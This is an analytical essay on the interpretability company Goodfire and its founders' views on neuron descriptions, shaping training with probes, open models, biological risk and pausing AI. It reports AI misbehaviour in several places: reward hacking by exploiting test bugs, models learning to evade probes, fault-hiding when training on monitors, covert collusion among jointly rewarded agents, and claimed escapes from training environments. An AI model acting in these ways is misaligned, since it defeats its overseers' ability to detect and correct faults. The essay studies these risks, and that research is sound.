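Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, has long been sceptical of neuron descriptions. In 2023 he and his colleagues tested the descriptions from Cammarata's OpenAI project and found that even the most confident had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts they were supposed to represent. They also questioned whether neurons were the right level of analysis. The newer work by Tigges and colleagues partly answers the causal objection. When they disabled a neuron and substituted the activity that its description predicted, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage,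 at least where the neuron fires strongly.

Jacob Hilton replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, but his figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things. A person could know the main function of every neuron and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. To meet Nanda's pragmatic standard, a catalogue of neurons would also have to help with a real safety problem more than a simple probe does. It might do so in a case like the party question, where a probe could flag the bad answer but wouldn't show which neuron was too weak.

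Balsam's view falls between his colleague's and Hilton's. He said in 2026 that MLPs, where the neurons are, are fairly easy to interpret overall, which supports Cammarata. But he expects attention and the stream of activations between layers to need other tools, and he insists that nobody will understand a model without understanding how its features relate to one another. His comparison to tangled code is also hard to reconcile with "already clean".

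He agrees with Hilton that the task is far from finished, and thinks that large models are too complex for any person to hold in their head. He proposes that swarms of agents study the pieces, check one another's findings and pass summaries up to a human. He told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent can do brilliant work and still miss a detail that invalidates the result, so those summaries would need careful checking.

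## His positions on shaping training, open models and slowing AI

Balsam wants developers to use interpretability while they train a model, so that it comes out right and doesn't need steering afterwards. Goodfire calls this intentional design. He and McGrath explained it in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, again with Nathan Labenz, who holds a small stake in Goodfire. Balsam discussed it again in the Silico interview that summer, along with open models, biological risk and a pause in AI development.

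### Intentional design

After each batch of training examples, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how to adjust every constant in the model to slightly reduce its error on those examples. There can be billions of adjustments, and none is labeled with its effect on the model's behavior, so developers usually wait for the run to finish, see how the model behaves, and change the data if they don't like the result.

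McGrath would rather correct a model's course during training. That requires ways to observe where training is heading and to change it, and he thinks interpretability can provide the first. Balsam compares interpretability to a map of the loss landscape, an imaginary terrain in which height is the model's error and training moves downhill. Several valleys may be equally low, but the model behaves well in only some of them.

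In another of Goodfire's pirate examples, a developer trains a model on arithmetic problems whose answers are in pirate speech. One training step would change the activations by *g*, and a feature has direction *w*. The product *g·w* is large when the step strengthens that feature, so arithmetic and pirate speech should both score highly. A second language model could use each example's scores to select arithmetic as the feature to keep and pirate speech as the one to drop.

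Removing the pirate speech is the hard part. The obvious method is to delete the pirate portion of every change training makes to the model, but McGrath said this works very poorly. Training on the same data still pushes the model toward pirate speech, and many parts of the model can produce it, so training strengthens a part that the deletion didn't reach. He calls this fighting backprop, and thinks developers who try it always lose.

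He prefers methods that change what a model learns from its training data, such as inoculation prompting. If a model earns reward by exploiting a bug in a test when its instructions imply that it shouldn't, it also learns to ignore instructions. Telling the model that exploits are allowed prevents this. Balsam would eventually like to freeze the circuits that already work (a circuit is a group of parts that together carry out one computation) and train only the others. Engineers already freeze whole layers, so he sees this as a more precise version of an ordinary practice.

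### Using a probe to reduce hallucinations

Goodfire's first demonstration dealt with hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. The team began by having Google's Gemini 2.5 check a model's claims with web search. This was slow, and McGrath said using it for every reward during training would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Instead, the team paid for one set of labels and trained a probe to predict them from the model's activations.

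According to McGrath, a model registers when it is making something up because people do this all over the internet, so the model learns to represent it, and because it needs that ability to write fiction.

The team used the probe in two ways. First, while the model was answering a question, the system inserted a phrase such as "wait, let me check that" whenever the probe fired. The model then often corrected itself from memory, which also stopped it from making more errors based on the original one.

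The second use was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a score determines which kinds it will produce more often. The student model wrote an answer, and a frozen copy of the original model read it with the probe attached. If *p* is the probe's estimate that a statement is invented, training maximised, in simplified form,

−*p* − β*D*,

where *D* measures how far the student's wording has drifted from the original model's. The copy never changed, so the student could affect the probe only through the words it wrote.

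A model could do well on this score by answering "I don't know" to everything, so the team counted the claims in long answers and found no drop. Scores on general benchmarks moved by about one percentage point in either direction, which McGrath attributed to noise. The team could also compare the probe's results with Gemini's, and never saw the student model learn to evade the probe. A few answers stopped abruptly, and Goodfire put the worst of them in a public viewer. When training went on too long, the model became incoherent.

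McGrath said it worked better than he had expected. But he agreed with Labenz that the inserted phrases caused much of the improvement, so part of the success came from monitoring, not training. Gemini supplied both the probe's labels and the later checks, so any mistake Gemini makes consistently would have gone undetected in both.

### Predicting what data will teach a model

Developers can also use features before training starts. Goodfire calls this predictive data debugging and tested it on the Olmo 3 model from Ai2, an institute that publishes its models' training data and intermediate versions. Ai2 described the work in September 2026.

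The experiment concerned preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Olmo's preference dataset, Dolci, has hundreds of thousands of examples, too many for anyone to read. Balsam believes that this late stage of training mostly makes a model more likely to do things it can already do, though he acknowledges that this is somewhat debated. If he is right, the features active while the model reads an example should indicate what training on that example will strengthen.

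Preference training had made Olmo more capable, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this problem to training pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The team then tested targeted changes meant to reduce harmful compliance while keeping the gains in capability.

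The method also revealed that preference training made Olmo more willing to write stories in response to a cluster of fan-fiction prompts about characters relaxing in a pond, passing gas and killing the fish. The result is silly but persuasive, because nobody would have thought to test for it, and an ordinary safety test detects only the behaviours its designers have thought of. Ai2 has an interest in advertising what its open data makes possible, though that openness also lets outsiders repeat the work.

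A developer can remove the offending examples, or keep them and penalise the model for learning the unwanted feature. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the two remedies had about the same effect and side effects, which was his favourite finding. He also said that Goodfire had replicated the results on the much larger Kimi and GLM models.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

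The main objection to intentional design is that penalizing a model during training for signs of a fault can remove the signs and leave the fault, as OpenAI and others have found. Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique".

Suppose a model makes 100 false statements and a probe detects 90 of them, but after training the probe detects only 9. The model may now make about 10 false statements, or it may still make 100, most of which the probe no longer detects. The probe's readings are the same in both cases, but in the second the developer has the same fault as before and has lost a reliable way to detect it.

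Checking a model's claims with a search engine can distinguish these cases for hallucinations, but it can't show whether a model is deceiving its developers, and detecting deception is one of the main reasons for looking inside a model. Goodfire therefore succeeded on a problem where failure would have been easy to catch, and that success may not carry over to the problems where the technique would matter most. McGrath said that Anthropic plans to keep interpretability as a test, which loses its value once a model has been trained on its results.

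Balsam accepts much of this. In March he said he wouldn't recommend using the techniques to make a model less deceptive, and that some properties might be ones nobody should ever use them on. In the summer he repeated that current methods aren't ready for properties critical to alignment. But he objects that people want to forbid a whole family of techniques that is "radically understudied". Models evade the probe only some of the time, and he noted that the research group FAR AI had looked at the question too. He thinks a method might work in preference training but fail in a long run of reinforcement learning.

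He also doesn't believe that some perfect training setup will always produce aligned models if developers leave it alone. "I think we have to grab the steering wheel," he said. If future models keep learning after release, he expects monitoring won't be enough and controlling training will be the only hope. If their weights stay frozen, he thinks good monitoring could plausibly be enough.

The steering-wheel argument is weaker than it sounds. Balsam's critics object to training on the signals developers need to check the result, and few of them object to shaping a model, which all training does. A developer could accept everything Balsam says about shaping training and still keep some probes out of training. His own finding about remedies also supports the critics, because if removing examples works as well as a penalty, a cautious developer should remove the examples. That isn't always possible,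 since there may be too little data to spare, and in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own data.

Experiments could settle much of this. McGrath said that before using these methods on a frontier model he would want serious auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. Such games would be useful if they compared models treated with these methods to untreated ones. If auditors find the surviving faults equally often in both groups, and direct tests show that the treated models misbehave less, Balsam is right about that kind of fault. If the treated models misbehave as much as the untreated ones but auditors find their faults less often, his critics are right.

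The games would need long runs of reinforcement learning on large models, because that is where Balsam is least sure. They should also include conflicting incentives. Balsam suggested that hallucination might be partly a way of pleasing users who expect an answer, and McGrath thought it would be a good experiment to try reducing hallucinations while human raters rewarded confident answers. The original experiment did not include this conflict.

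McGrath's caution is more relevant now that Goodfire has agreed to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Engineers can monitor a run without training on what the monitors find, but when they see a fault, they will be tempted to train on it.

### Groups of agents

When Labenz asked which training methods developers should agree to avoid, Balsam named optimising a group of cooperating agents on a shared reward. He fears the agents would learn to work together in ways people can't perceive, and he said most of the extremely bad scenarios he can imagine fit that description.

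Balsam speculated, without offering evidence, that this was the most likely cause of "the OpenAI scenario", probably meaning that summer's security incidents. Josh Gottheimer (2026), a US congressman, said in a statement that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations.

The best counterargument to Balsam's view is that people can often measure only a group's result. If ten agents write a program together, a test shows whether the program works, but not which agent deserves the credit. Separate rewards might also teach the agents to look busy or undermine one another. Balsam's view allows for research, because the idea he called terrible was to "just let it run" without studying the effect on the models. He reconciles his view with his dislike of blanket bans in the same way.

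### Open models and biological risk

Balsam considers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, "purely net positive" for now. He regards the most capable models as cyber weapons and worries about handing them to anybody who wants them, but he believes that only a comparable model can defend against one. Anthropic and OpenAI have programmes that give defenders access to their best systems, but he said that these are very exclusive and leave out a lot of startups. An open model like Kimi gives those companies something to defend themselves with.

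Attackers can download the same model, and nobody can recall it. Balsam concedes that it isn't very hard to retrain an open model for malicious use. He answers that the worst actors already have better models than Kimi. That may be true of governments and well-funded gangs, but it is less likely to be true of everyone else. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic has warned that people could misuse open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but insists that it has never advocated a ban. The laboratories could also help defenders by letting more of them into their programmes.

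His case for open models is much weaker in biology. A company can use a model to find a security hole in its software and close it within days, but a hospital gets no comparable protection from a model that could help someone design a virus, because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

Yet Balsam is "pretty worried" about biology. Labenz had asked him about a report that researchers had used a generative model to create new viruses that infect only bacteria. He replied that the cyber incidents had happened in weird and surprising ways, and that a biological danger could become real in the same way. The obvious counterargument is that a biological attack needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, each of which gives the authorities a chance to stop it. The cyber incidents are a reason to distrust reassuring forecasts, because they show that people are bad at foreseeing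 how an accident will happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a biological disaster is.

Developers may be able to keep most of the benefit of open models. Labenz described work by AE Studio and Anthropic that confines certain kinds of knowledge to a few parts of a model during training, so that a developer can remove those parts before publishing the model. Balsam admires the work and considers it close in spirit to Goodfire's. A developer could perhaps remove dangerous knowledge of biology but keep the cyber skills that defenders need.

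### The letter and the pause

Balsam said he had signed the letter asking for international cooperation to "control and slow down the progress of AI". In the introduction, Labenz identifies the letter as *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of AI companies dated 28 July 2026. Balsam's description is stronger than the text, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools would be ready in case slowing down ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

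The interview is the only evidence that Balsam signed. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the signatory list on launch day, and neither Balsam nor Goodfire is among the copy's 1,134 entries. The list later grew to at least 1,324, so he probably signed after the launch.

Some people think the letter is too weak. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* strongly endorses it, but includes a complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the letter treats security measures and oversight as though they could contain machines that improve themselves. In September, a group of New York lawmakers went further than the letter, calling on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it (New York State Assembly, 2026).

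Balsam said that, ideally, developers would build perhaps one more generation of models and then pause "for a little while". He expects that generation to transform the economy and speed up science, with mostly manageable risks. People could use the pause to work out whether they were wise enough to continue.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the standard reply, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The letter's proposed answer is an international effort, which depends on China agreeing to take part. In his case for open models, Balsam argued that America's adversaries would have developed the technology anyway, and that training a model close to the frontier has become easier. If he is right, a pause is even harder to achieve, because it would have to bind a growing number of developers.

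The timing is also questionable. The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to control it. One more generation of models might be enough to automate that research. Balsam gave no reason for setting the limit after one more generation, and people could make the same case for another once that one was finished.

### Wanting a slowdown while selling speed

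Silico automates AI research. Balsam, who was promoting it in the same interview, hopes it will let researchers do in days what used to take months. It's meant especially for interpretability, but he called it "pretty general purpose", and one early user, Prime Intellect, is automating the later stages of training. An agreement to pace automated AI development could well cover Silico.

He answers that research produces the protections against AI as well as its benefits. He wants to get as many people as possible working on the safety problems, and also to build institutions that can "slow the roller coaster a little bit". He also denied that Goodfire was "secretly doing RSI in the back room", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. As evidence, he said the company had published nearly all its research. In March, though, McGrath had said Goodfire was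 being "a little bit more cagey" about intentional design than he liked, partly for commercial reasons and partly in case the work proved dangerous.

The two aims can fit together if Silico speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the research that leads to dangerous capabilities. If safety research advances at speed *s*, and a dangerous capability needs *C* units of other research, which advances at speed *c*, then the capability arrives after *C*/*c* years, when safety researchers have done *sC*/*c* units of work. A tool that multiplies *s* by *a* and *c* by *b* multiplies that total by *a*/*b*. If Silico tripled the speed of safety research and raised the other by half, safety researchers would get twice as much done before the capability arrived. If it sped up both equally, they would get no more done and the capability would arrive sooner.

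A pause would improve the trade-off, because safety researchers could keep using Silico while work on more capable models stopped. It would also suit Goodfire, because developers would be pausing to gain the kind of understanding it sells. Without a pause, the outcome depends on who uses Silico and for what. Goodfire's grants help safety researchers, and Balsam said the company would let a user remove refusals from a small model but not from an agent with trillions of parameters. These measures favour safety work and block some of the worst misuse, but they don't stop a paying customer from using Silico to build a more capable model.
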